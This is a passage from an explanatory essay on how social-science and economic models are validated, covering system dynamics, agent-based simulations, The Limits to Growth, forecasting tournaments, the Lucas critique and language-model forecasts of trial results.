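Take an invented country with 250 million tonnes of ore in the ground, whose mines dig 1 million tonnes in the first year. The ore is a stock and mining drains it. Factories use the ore and reinvest part of their earnings, so they grow by 4% a year, and mining grows with them. After n years the mines have dug

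(1.04ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.04 million tonnes

so the ore runs out after about 61 years. Twice as much ore would last only 78 years. A fuller model would add a second feedback, in which scarce ore costs more to dig and leaves less money for new factories, so that growth slows and reverses.

People find this kind of reasoning hard. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, reports showing 172 people at MIT's business school a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a store each minute. Only 42% could tell when the store was fullest, the point when departures began to exceed arrivals. This difficulty is a good reason to use a computer, but the computer only works out what the modeller's rules imply.

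### Simulated actors

An agent-based model simulates individual people or firms, called agents, that respond to one another. The overall outcome comes from their interactions rather than from a rule the modeller writes for it. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd of 100 people who will each join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else, another needs one other rioter, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The person who needs nobody starts, the next one joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two other rioters replaces the person who needs one, only the first person riots.

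The average number of rioters that people need to see before they join in has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A modeller could therefore describe nearly every agent correctly and still get the total number of rioters completely wrong, so a wrong total does not necessarily mean that the modeller misunderstood rioters.

*Alternative Approaches to the Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Moss, 2008) describes an artificial stock exchange that Hoffmann and colleagues designed partly from a survey of Dutch investors. Each simulated investor gets a hint about the next price, weighs it against the neighbours' hints and places an order. The program calculates a new price from the orders, and the investors may then change their rules. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the results with data from the Dutch exchange. Moss objects that they did not discuss how their way of setting prices relates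 to a real exchange, where brokers and dealers handle the orders. Even if the simulated prices matched the real ones, that would not show how the two ways of setting prices are related.

### Forrester and Senge's tests

In 1980, Forrester and Peter Senge listed 17 tests for system dynamics models. Most of them also suit agent-based models. Zagonel and Corbet restate the tests as questions in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*.

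Tests of structure check whether a model's rules agree with what people already know about the system. A single known fact that contradicts a rule counts against the model, without any new data. Sterman found such a contradiction in DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that the economist William Nordhaus published in the early 1990s. Of every 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide that the simulated economy emits, 36 never enter the air, and the model doesn't track where they go. The rest gradually leaves the air and never returns. In reality, the carbon goes into the oceans, soil and plants, which absorb less as they fill up. Sterman adds that correcting this produces more warming from the same emissions, which weakens Nordhaus's case for keeping carbon taxes low. Nordhaus's later version tracks the carbon.

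In an extreme-conditions test, the modeller sets an input to a value that it may never take and checks whether the result is absurd. If the simulated factories keep running after the ore they need has run out, the model is wrong. The transport office's one-line equation failed this test when it predicted infinitely many riders on free buses.

To test whether a model reproduces past behaviour, the modeller starts it in an earlier year and compares its output with the historical record. System dynamicists care most about the pattern of change, such as growth, decline or a cycle of a certain length. If a real business swings up and down every few years, a model of it fails when it always settles to a steady level, or when it swings only because its builder feeds in the real swings.

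Sometimes a simulation produces an effect that nobody had noticed in the real system. Suppose a model of a city's buses predicts that cancelling late buses also reduces morning ridership, because people who can't ride home don't ride in. If ticket records show no such drop, the model has a fault. If they show the drop, they support the model more strongly than an ordinary fit would, because nobody adjusted the model to produce that result.

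Finally, a modeller can predict how a new policy will change the system's behaviour, then check the prediction once someone adopts the policy. The model fails if the behaviour changes in another direction, or if a cycle that the policy should have removed continues. Forrester rejected forecasts of particular events, but this test only requires predicting a pattern of behaviour.

Zagonel and Corbet note that Sterman's 2000 textbook kept most of the list but dropped the tests of predicted behaviour. This omission is strange, because these tests are the hardest to pass by adjusting the model. Zagonel and Corbet also quote George Richardson, a leading system dynamicist, who worried that many modellers might use none of the list because it was so long.

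### Why a good fit to the past is weak evidence

In the ore example, the factories grow by 4% a year for 61 years whether the ground holds 250 million tonnes of ore, 500 million or an unlimited amount. All three models would fit 50 years of output data perfectly, but their predictions for the next 50 years differ greatly.

Measures of fit can also give the wrong model a better score. Suppose a bus company's ridership follows a four-year cycle, and three models are meant to reproduce it (figures in thousands).

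| Year | Actual riders | Model that is always 10 too high | Model that is a year late | Model with no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 110 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| Mean squared error | | 100 | 100 | 50 |

The model with no cycle has the smallest error, though it would be useless to anyone who wants to know why ridership rises and falls. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, recommends splitting the error into three parts:

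mean squared error = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (1 − r) × the product of the standard deviations

Here r is the correlation between the model's figures and the real ones. The whole error comes from the difference in averages for the model that is always too high, from the imperfect correlation for the model that runs late, and from the difference in standard deviations for the model with no cycle. For someone studying the cycle, running late is a less serious fault than having no cycle.

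Sterman argues that a system dynamics model can be tested against the whole historical record, because its builder takes the parameters from interviews, surveys and engineering data rather than from the curves the model has to match. This is a good argument when the builder works that way. But many modellers change a few parameters by hand until the model matches the record, which then can't serve as a test.

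### Three models and the data that came later

Wayne Wakeland adjusted two of his models by hand in this way and had an algorithm fit a third. *Prediction--the Quintessential Policy Model Validation Test* compares the predictions of all three with data that their calibration had not used. Wakeland calibrated a model of the fishing and regulation of Pacific yellowtail rockfish with data up to 2000 and compared its predictions with data from 2001 onwards. He calibrated another, of the misuse of opioid painkillers in the United States, with data up to 2008 and checked it against data from 2009–2013.

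| Outcome | Average error, fitting the past | Average error, predicting later data |
|---|---|---|
| Rockfish: weight of spawning fish | 19% | 14% |
| Rockfish: catch that regulators consider acceptable | 24% | 51% |
| Rockfish: actual catch | 27% | 601% |
| Opioids: people starting misuse each year | 10% | 7% |
| Opioids: total people misusing | 9% | 14% |
| Opioids: overdose deaths | 22% | 3% |

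Regulators had cut back fishing for yellowtail because the same nets catch two depleted species, which the model left out. The catch fell from 3,735 tonnes in 2000 to 551 in 2003. Wakeland accepts that the model couldn't have predicted this, but concludes that a model for advising regulators would need to include those species.

The 14% error for spawning fish is larger than that of a benchmark rule that assumes no change. Wakeland's revised data put the stock at 17,909 tonnes in 2000, and a forecast that it would stay there would have been off by only about 5% on average over the next five years, though a forecaster at the time had less reliable figures to start from.

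The opioid model's errors are small, but it failed to predict that both the number of people starting to misuse opioids and the total number of misusers would fall. Wakeland points out that the prediction assumed unchanged policy, whereas the maker of OxyContin had introduced a pill that was harder to abuse and nearly all states had begun to monitor prescriptions. These changes may fully explain the missed declines, but to find out, he would have to add both to the model and run it again.

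His third model simulated pressure inside the skulls of injured children rather than a social system, but it shows most clearly that a model can predict much worse than it fits. Its average error was 0.82 times the normal variation in a patient's pressure during the part of a session he used to fit it, and 1.90 times during the part he predicted. Always guessing the patient's average pressure would have given an error of 1 on the same scale. Wakeland and his colleagues stopped trying to model individual patients because the same child could respond in opposite ways on different days.

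Wakeland recommends that anyone who builds a model to compare policies should predict data they have not seen. Holding back part of the data is enough if software chooses the parameters, but if the modeller chooses them by hand, it is safer to predict the future or to avoid looking at recent data until the predictions are on record. He admits that three models by one researcher may not be representative, but the recommendation doesn't depend much on them, since it follows from how easy it is to fit a curve one has already seen.

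### The world model of *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known system dynamics model simulates the world's population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, such as ore and oil. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues at MIT developed it from an earlier model by Forrester and published the results in 1972. They concluded that if existing trends continued, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most likely result was a sudden, uncontrollable fall in population and industry.

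In the standard run, industry has to spend more and more on extracting scarce resources, until it can no longer replace its worn-out machines. Industrial output falls, then food, then population. When the team doubled the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Only runs in which people deliberately limited both births and industrial growth led to a stable world. The book was offering pattern predictions, so it left the vertical scales off its charts and kept the dates vague to focus readers on the shape of the curves.

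Critics attacked the model's assumptions. In 1973 Nordhaus called Forrester's earlier version "measurement without data" and showed that modest changes to its rules altered its projections. A group at the University of Sussex found that adding steady technical progress could postpone the collapse indefinitely. In the invented country, if factories need 2% less ore per product each year, the 250 million tonnes of ore last 92 years instead of 61. If they need 5% less, mining shrinks by 1.2% a year and the total mined never exceeds about 83 million tonnes. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a critique for the RAND Corporation, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable the model was for guiding policy.

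The critics were right that the simulated collapse depended on how fast technology improves, which nobody could know in 1972, but unlimited progress was also an assumption. Sterman, who first learned the subject from Forrester and the Meadowses, points out that in Nordhaus's own later models economic growth fades with no cause given.

In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared data for 1970 to 2000 with three scenarios from *The Limits to Growth* and found that the standard run came closest. The test was fair because the model predated the data, but it was also easy. Population, output and pollution were already rising in 1970, so simply extending those trends would have matched much of the data.

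The standard run makes a riskier prediction for later years. Turner wrote in 2014 that the collapse in this run begins in about 2015, with a sharp fall in industrial output per person. But world manufacturing output per person was higher in the early 2020s than in 2015. Either resources were larger than the standard run assumes, or something else in the model is wrong. It is reasonable to blame the resource assumption, because the book also included a run with twice the resources.

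In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios. The two closest were the one with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and one with very rapid technical progress, in which output declines without a collapse. The standard run was no longer among the closest. The scenario in which people deliberately stabilise the world fitted worst, though the differences were often still small. The data are therefore evidence against the standard run's dates, and somewhat against the view that people have already chosen to stabilise the world. They don't yet show whether a collapse is coming, because the two closest scenarios separate clearly only after 2020.

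Waiting for output to fall is a slow way to separate them. In the ore example, output is the same for six decades whether or not the factories learn to save ore, but if they save 5% a year, each product needs 40% less ore after ten years. Researchers could look for similar early differences in the world model, such as in resource use per unit of output or the damage pollution does to harvests.

In 2023 another group, led by Arjuna Nebel, re-estimated the model's parameters from recent data, and the new version again showed a collapse beginning within about a decade. Only later data can test this prediction, because the group fitted the parameters to past data. If industrial and food output per person are still rising in the late 2030s, that version will have failed.

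### A challenge that got one answer

At a conference in 2019, after a talk by the modeller Gary Polhill, the audience argued about whether any simulation had ever predicted something about a complex social system. Edmonds, Polhill and Hales (2019) then asked in *Predicting Social Systems* for documented examples from anyone's work. In a later post on the paper's forum page, Edmonds reported that one person had offered a possible example, but it explained data that were already known. He had also begun surveying the literature and had found no convincing case of a prediction made before the fact. The pandemic models of the time did not change his mind, because their builders kept adjusting them to the latest figures.

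A call for examples on a forum is a weak survey, and some modellers who had made good predictions may never have seen it. Many modellers also build simulations to understand a process and never write down a prediction. But the people who read the call were specialists with good reason to want an example. If successful predictions were common, they would probably have sent more than one.

Edmonds (2023), in *The practice and rhetoric of prediction*, recommends that agent-based modellers avoid suggesting that their models can predict until others have checked this independently and more than once. Chattoe-Brown (2022), in *Is Agent-Based Modelling the Future of Prediction?*, is more hopeful, arguing that the method can make a distinctive contribution to prediction in social science. The two positions are compatible, because agent-based models may turn out to predict well even if, as Edmonds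 complains, too many people talk as if they already did.

### Simulated economies

Several recent simulators use machine-learning systems to represent the people in an economy. In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on American household surveys from 2014 to 2018 and joined them to standard equations for firms, banks and government. They compared the simulated households with real ones from 2020 to 2024. The simulated spread of spending across households overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, but much of this match comes from starting the networks with what each household actually spent earlier. The typical error was 0.88 of the normal variation for changes in a household's spending and 0.94 for changes in working hours, where predicting the same average change for every household would have scored 1.

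The simulator, started from 2014 data, did not predict the fall in output in 2020. When Mi and colleagues imposed a cut in working hours for that year, output and consumption fell and government debt rose relative to output, as happened in reality. This tested only the direction of changes given the cut, and it was a fairly easy test because output falls in almost any model when people work less. The recovery in 2021 was a better test. Simulated output grew by 5.2%, against an actual 6.1%, but simulated consumption grew by 3.1%, against an actual 8.5%.

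Mi and colleagues also simulated policies that no government has tried. In one simulation, the United States borrows heavily early on, and government debt reaches 180% of annual output by 2018. Output rises by about 0.1% in their simulator and falls by about 0.5% in an established economic model. They acknowledge that such scenarios have "no observed ground truth", so the comparison can't show which model is right.

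A language model then used the simulator to choose tax rates, and simulated output in 2025 was 8.9% to 10.3% higher than when it chose without the simulator. This shows that the language model can find policies that score well in the simulator. If the simulator overestimates how much harder people work when taxes fall, the language model will choose policies that benefit from the error, which will inflate the gain.

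In other simulators that Mi and colleagues cite, language models play the households, traders or competing firms. These simulators have an additional problem with held-back data, because a language model's training text may include thousands of articles about, for example, the slump of 2020. Simulated households that cut their spending in that year may be repeating the training text instead of responding to their circumstances. Removing the date from the instructions may not help if the circumstances reveal it. A clean test needs to use events from after the training text ends and record the predictions before those events happen.

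## Forecasting specific events

Forecasts of specific events are easy to test. A forecaster states the probability that an event will happen by a given date, and the forecast is scored against the outcome. Researchers have scored more than a million such forecasts and learned a lot about forecasters from them. The scores are harder to use as evidence about models, because a person can forecast well without any model and a sound model can forecast badly.

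### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each possible outcome, the scorer takes the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the squares. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster gave him a 60% chance of staying. He stayed, so the score is

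(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32

If he had gone, the score would have been 0.72. Lower is better, a perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Some scorers count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every figure. Mellers and colleagues report the halved figures for this example, 0.16 and 0.36.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes that Assad has a 60% chance expects to score 0.48 by reporting 60%, 0.50 by reporting 50%, and 0.80 by claiming to be certain. A single question reveals little about skill, since events with a 40% chance happen often. Distinguishing good forecasters from lucky ones requires an average over many questions.

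Numerical probabilities also prevent misunderstandings. In 1961 the American joint chiefs of staff thought a plan to invade Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, so hardly any result contradicts it. They also list excuses forecasters make for failed predictions, such as that the event nearly happened or that it will happen eventually. A closing date rules out the second excuse, and a forecaster who gave a 95% chance to an event that nearly happened still gets a bad score.

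An event forecast also has no "other things equal" clause, so the forecaster can't blame a failure on outside causes. But for the same reason, the score doesn't identify which part of the forecaster's reasoning was wrong.

### Experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of expert forecasts in 2005, using about 29,000 predictions that he had collected over almost twenty years from 284 experts on politics and economics. For each question, the experts divided ten points among three outcomes. Collins gives an example in *Expert Political Judgment*, where the outcomes are economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple rules that extended past trends. Experts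 who appeared most in the news tended to do worse than less famous ones.

Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs," who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes," who draw on many, using terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. The hedgehogs forecast less accurately, particularly over the long term in their own fields. This is evidence against relying on a single theory to forecast everything, but a hedgehog's theory may still be right about the one influence it describes.

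The experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was nothing to win. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a contest in which five university teams forecast hundreds of events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most questions closed within a year, and that IARPA chose them so that a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%.

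The Good Judgment Project, the team that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led, won every year. In the first two years, its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts. That figure includes the last days before a question closed, when the answer was often nearly certain. A more informative comparison is with a control group of untrained volunteers working alone, whose simple average the team beat by 60%. Each year the project also put its top 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams. Their scores did not slip back the following year, as they should have if the forecasters had merely been lucky.

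The forecasters used little political theory. The project trained people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to avoid common biases. Of the habits the researchers measured, how often people updated their forecasts was the best predictor of accuracy. A forecaster who knows how often embattled presidents survive a given year can do well on the Assad question without knowing why some of them survive.

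Tetlock and colleagues distinguish testing theories from testing theorists. A tournament mostly tests theorists. But the project also randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training, and to work in teams or alone, to measure the effect of each. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, as did working with others. Because assignment was random, these results are better evidence about the psychology of judgement than any team's final rank. Tetlock and colleagues also want rival schools of thought to agree beforehand which results would make each of them less confident. A forecast is then evidence about a theory, because the theorists have committed to what the theory implies.

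### Social trends and individual lives

A tournament for social scientists came closer to this. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked teams for monthly forecasts of up to 12 American trends, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received 39 months of past data and forecast the next year. That November, 120 teams received six more months of data and forecast the next half-year.

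The organisers compared the teams with three benchmarks: the past average, a random walk (the latest value plus chance movements like those of the past), and a straight-line trend. The scientists were significantly better than all three on only one of the 12 trends in the first tournament and on five in the second. For polarisation, their error in the second tournament was about twice that of the straight line. In the first tournament the organisers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public, and the scientists did significantly better than them on four trends and no better on the other eight.

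The record is poor, but it is an imperfect test of social science. About half of the teams used only intuition or theory, with no data model, and they did worse than those that used the data. Teams with published work on a trend did somewhat better. Simple statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones, and a team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The year also began with a pandemic, and the largest errors came in its first six months. Even a correct theory of how isolation affects life satisfaction would have needed a forecast of how isolated people would be.

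A theory can do better when it concerns slow changes. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* reports forecasts from a theory of how moral arguments shift opinion. The researchers registered the forecasts before the 2021 survey used to test them. On 60 questions in that survey, the typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for the benchmark they had chosen. Extending past trends did exactly as well as the theory, so the test is no reason to prefer the theory over that simpler method.

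Predicting individuals is harder still. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data covered 4,242 families and 12,942 variables from birth to age nine. The 160 teams also saw the age-15 outcomes for half the families, while the organisers held back the rest. Predicting this holdout sample was easier than forecasting outcomes that had not yet happened would have been.

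The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, which means that their typical error was only 11% smaller than that of predicting the average. For the other four outcomes they reached about 0.05, which means an error 2.5% smaller. A benchmark with four variables (the mother's race, education and marital status, and an earlier measure of the outcome) did almost as well. The entries were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so accuracy was probably limited by the data or by how unpredictable lives are, and not by the skill of any team.

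Researchers had published more than 750 articles from these data. Salganik and colleagues suggest that social scientists may understand less than they thought, that prediction is a bad measure of understanding, or that existing theories are right but don't explain why lives are so unpredictable. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families to look for the causes of this unpredictability.

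The arithmetic supports the second suggestion, at least for research on causes. Suppose a programme raises school grades by 0.2 standard deviations, which is a good result for a school programme, and half the children take part. Knowing who took part then gives an R² of about 0.01, so it barely helps to predict a particular child's grades. A large enough trial would still measure the effect precisely, and a ministry would be right to pay for the programme. But poor prediction of individual outcomes is a problem for officials who want to use predictions about single families, for example in child protection.

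### Exchange rates and national economies

Economists have been testing forecasts against benchmark rules for longer than other social scientists. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading exchange rate models, which explained the dollar's value by factors such as money supplies, national incomes and interest rates. The models forecast the dollar's rate against the mark, the yen, the pound and an average of currencies, one to twelve months ahead. None of them beat the benchmark forecast that the rate would stay the same.

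Meese and Rogoff made the test easier for the models by giving them the true later values of money, income and interest rates, as the transport office did when it put the true fuel price into its equation. So wrong forecasts of those inputs can't explain the failure, which must come from the equations or from influences missing from them. Later researchers have found models that beat the benchmark for some currencies and periods, but few that do so reliably.

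Even so, the result is less damaging to exchange-rate theory than it looks. If traders trusted a forecast that the dollar would rise by 10% next month, they would buy dollars today, and the price would rise today. In 2005 Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed that, under standard theory, the exchange rate should be close to a random walk when traders care mostly about the distant future and changes in its underlying causes persist. Even a correct model would then struggle to beat a forecast of "no change". But this is a weak defence of the theory, because a wrong model can fail in the same way.

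Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian reported in 2001 that, since 1984, models using unemployment to forecast American inflation had done no better than assuming that next year's inflation would equal last year's. Central banks now use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent households and firms that plan ahead in an economy subject to random shocks. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak compared a standard DSGE model's forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve's staff and a purely statistical model. The DSGE forecasts were about as accurate as the others, but all three sets were very poor at predicting growth and inflation.

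In 2023 Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published an agent-based model of Austria with millions of simulated people and firms. They described it as the first agent-based model to compete with statistical and DSGE models on data it had not used. This is a better record than that of the agent-based models in Edmonds's survey, but the researchers compared the models on past data rather than publishing forecasts in advance.

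Edge and Gürkaynak concluded that forecasts from a calm period are a poor way to judge models. In their DSGE model, a central bank that responds strongly to inflation keeps it near target, and the remaining variation is random. The model itself therefore implies that inflation will be hard to forecast when policy is good. Similarly, when a thermostat holds a house at 20 degrees, anyone who predicts 20 degrees every day will match or beat a physicist with a model of heat loss. If the owner switches the heating off in January, that prediction will be badly wrong, but the physicist can use the model and a weather forecast to calculate how cold the house will get.

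### When a new policy breaks a good forecast

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relation that forecasts well under one policy can fail when the government changes that policy, because people form their plans with the current policy in mind. This argument is called the Lucas critique.

For example, suppose that firms hire more people when prices rise faster than they and their workers expected when they agreed on wages, so that

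unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. For decades inflation moves around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. A statistician who has never thought about expectations plots the two series and finds

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

This equation forecasts unemployment well year after year, on new data as well as old. The government then treats it as a lasting trade-off and permanently raises inflation to 6% to cut unemployment to 3%. This may work for a year, but then workers expect 6% inflation and ask for wages to match, and unemployment returns to 5%. The constant 6 in the equation was 5 plus half of the 2% inflation that people used to expect, and the new policy changed what they expected. In the 1970s many rich countries had high inflation and high unemployment together, which economists who had relied on such a trade-off had not foreseen.

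An economist could have predicted 5% from the first equation, but only by also knowing how people form their expectations. If people took ten years to notice the change, unemployment would have stayed low for most of a decade. The critique is therefore a reason to worry about any forecasting relation, but the size of the forecast error depends on how people behave, which the critique doesn't specify.

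Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, measured how much a policy change harms forecasts. The study used simulated economies, where the policy can change while everything else stays the same. Xu trained several forecasters, from linear regression to transformers (the neural networks behind language models), on data from eight DSGE models. The forecasters learned under one policy rule and predicted the next period under another. Xu gave them that period's random shocks, so their errors came only from a wrong account of how the economy moves. In the table, an error of 1 equals the normal variation of the economy's variables under the old rule.

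| New policy | Linear regression, trained on one rule | Linear regression, trained on many | Transformer, trained on one rule | Transformer, trained on many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
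| The same, in a 230-variable model of the euro area and the US | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Under the old spending rule, the forecasters' errors had been between 0.004 and 0.08, so no one could have foreseen their later failures from that record. The first three changes moved the simulated economy to a state it had not been in before, and the forecasters failed. The stricter central bank kept the economy within its usual range, and they did fairly well. This suggests a rough rule for real forecasters, that a relation is most reliable under a new policy if the policy keeps the economy within its past range.

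Training on many rules cut the errors for the first three policies by factors of about 9 to 670, with no more data than before. For the euro area, however, the transformer trained on many rules did worse, probably because the network was too small to learn so much at once.

The rules in the test lay within the range of the wider training data, so the forecasters were filling gaps rather than predicting something entirely new. The same DSGE models generated both the training and test data. A real country has only one history, so an economist who wanted the wider data would have to simulate them from a structural model, and any mistake in that model would pass into the forecaster. Xu acknowledges both problems. The experiment shows how much a correct structural model would help a forecaster, but not whether any existing model is correct. A roughly correct model may not be enough either, since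 for very large shocks a simplified version of the right model had about twice the error of a plain neural network (0.80 against 0.37).

### What a poor record shows about a model

It is easy to mistake a good forecasting record for a reason to trust the forecaster's advice about policy. The clerk who extended last year's fall in ridership and the statistician with the unemployment equation both forecast well, but neither could have told a government what its new policy would do. It is also easy to reject a sound model whose forecasts were wrong because somebody had to guess its inputs, as the Boston school forecasts might have led someone to do.

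Defenders of models can abuse the second point, though, by blaming the inputs for every bad forecast. A 2010 post on the economics website Econlib criticises the large models that economists used to estimate the effect of the American stimulus. It argues that the modeller's choices determined the answer, because there were only about 80 quarters of data and thousands of factors that might matter. According to the post, accurate forecasts of new data would have answered this criticism, but the models had never produced them. They had predicted unemployment close to 7% with the stimulus, but it was 9.7%.

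Jeff Hallman, a reader of the post, proposed a stricter test: impose the restrictions an economic theory implies on the statistical model that forecasts best, and check whether the forecasts improve. If they don't, Hallman considers the theory essentially worthless. Another reader replied that modeling the effect of a policy is easier than predicting the future.

The reply is right in principle. The post's example of an estimated effect is 1.6 million jobs, about 1% of the American labour force, and the unemployment forecast missed by more than twice that. An unexpectedly deep recession could produce such a miss even if the estimated effect was right. But the failed forecast provides no support for the estimate, so someone who wants the public to believe it needs other evidence, such as trials or comparisons of regions that received different amounts of money.

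How much a model's failure to beat a benchmark rule counts against it depends on whether a good model could have beaten the rule in the period tested. A model that predicts ridership from fares can't improve on a "no change" forecast in a decade when nobody changes the fares. If fares and fuel prices moved a great deal, and the forecaster had their true values, a model that contained the main causes of ridership should have beaten the benchmark, so a long run of failures is strong evidence that the model lacked them. Exchange-rate models failed under roughly these conditions, and they are hard to defend as guides to policy unless one accepts the argument that no model could have beaten the benchmark. The DSGE models of the calm decades had much less opportunity to beat it, so their failure is weaker evidence against them. But the failure isn't evidence for them either, and a central bank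 that relies on such a model is relying mainly on the model's assumptions.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

A forecast of an experiment's result falls between the two kinds of prediction. It is conditional, since it predicts what happens if researchers give some people a programme and not others, and the researchers then make that condition true. Random assignment removes most of the background noise, so the forecaster doesn't need to predict recessions or pandemics. But the forecaster can just write down a number, whereas entrants in the choice prediction competitions had to submit a working model.

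People are moderately good at forecasting specific events. The researchers who bet on which laboratory experiments would replicate were a little too optimistic, but their bets did help predict which ones would. In 2018 Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope reported how well 208 academics had predicted the effort of online workers under 15 incentives, such as payments, bonuses and appeals to charity. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with higher rank or more citations did no better than the others.

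Language models can now do the same task. A 2024 study by Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the results. The group published a version in *Nature* in 2026. A correlation doesn't show whether the predicted sizes are right, because it would be perfect even if every predicted effect were twice the true one.

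Another approach is to train a language model to answer as people do. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained one on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, the distribution of its simulated answers was 26% closer to that of real answers than the original model's was. But realistic answers don't guarantee good estimates of effects (*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026). Suppose that 50% of a control group support a policy, and 53% of people who have read an argument for it do. A simulator that predicts 51% for both groups is within two points of the truth each time, but it predicts that the argument has no effect.

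Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models to predict the size of treatment effects. The models had no internet access and worked from the descriptions that economists often register publicly before running a trial, which cover the programme and the outcomes to be measured. To keep the results out of the models' training data, she used only papers that first appeared after each model's knowledge cutoff. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised trials.

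For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, 862 questions from 21 papers were recent enough. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Part of that error is sampling noise in the trials. For the 19 papers where Vivalt could subtract the noise, the model's mean squared error was 0.015, compared with 0.038 and 0.032 for the two simple rules.

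By this measure, a forecast is about as informative as a trial with 140 people in each group, whose estimate also has a squared error of about 0.015. That is a lot of information for something that costs almost nothing. But it isn't enough to choose between models, which is harder, because the median error is about as large as the gap between the two rival models' predictions in the earlier example about trial sizes.

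The language models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. Vivalt suggests that economists concentrate their trials on questions where the ranges are wide and the answer could change a decision.

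Vivalt's sample favours the models in some ways. Her procedure began with 14,103 questions and dropped most of them because the papers didn't report a matching result. The trials also had detailed public plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. Some results may have leaked to the models despite her checks, although the forecasts still beat the benchmark after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had predicted best. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review, reports that language models predict the results of economic field experiments but have blind spots about gender, ethnicity and social norms.

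A successful forecast of this kind is evidence that the forecaster knows something about how people respond to programmes. It doesn't test any particular theory, because nobody can tell which assumptions produced it, but it can serve as a demanding benchmark. A modeller who tests a structural model against a trial, as Todd and Wolpin did, could also report what a language model had predicted from the trial's plan. If the structural model's prediction were no more accurate, the model would have to prove useful on questions that no trial has tested, such as the effect of a different payment schedule.

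The forecasts also share the limits of the trials they predict. A perfect forecast of the trial in the invented town with 60 vacancies would have made the training programme look useful, as the trial did, although the programme created no jobs.

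## Choosing between competing models

Every model is false in some respect, so an economist with enough data can show that any of them is wrong, including the transport office's equation. But the council still has to set a fare, and without the equation it would have to use the clerk's rule or a hunch, either of which may be worse.

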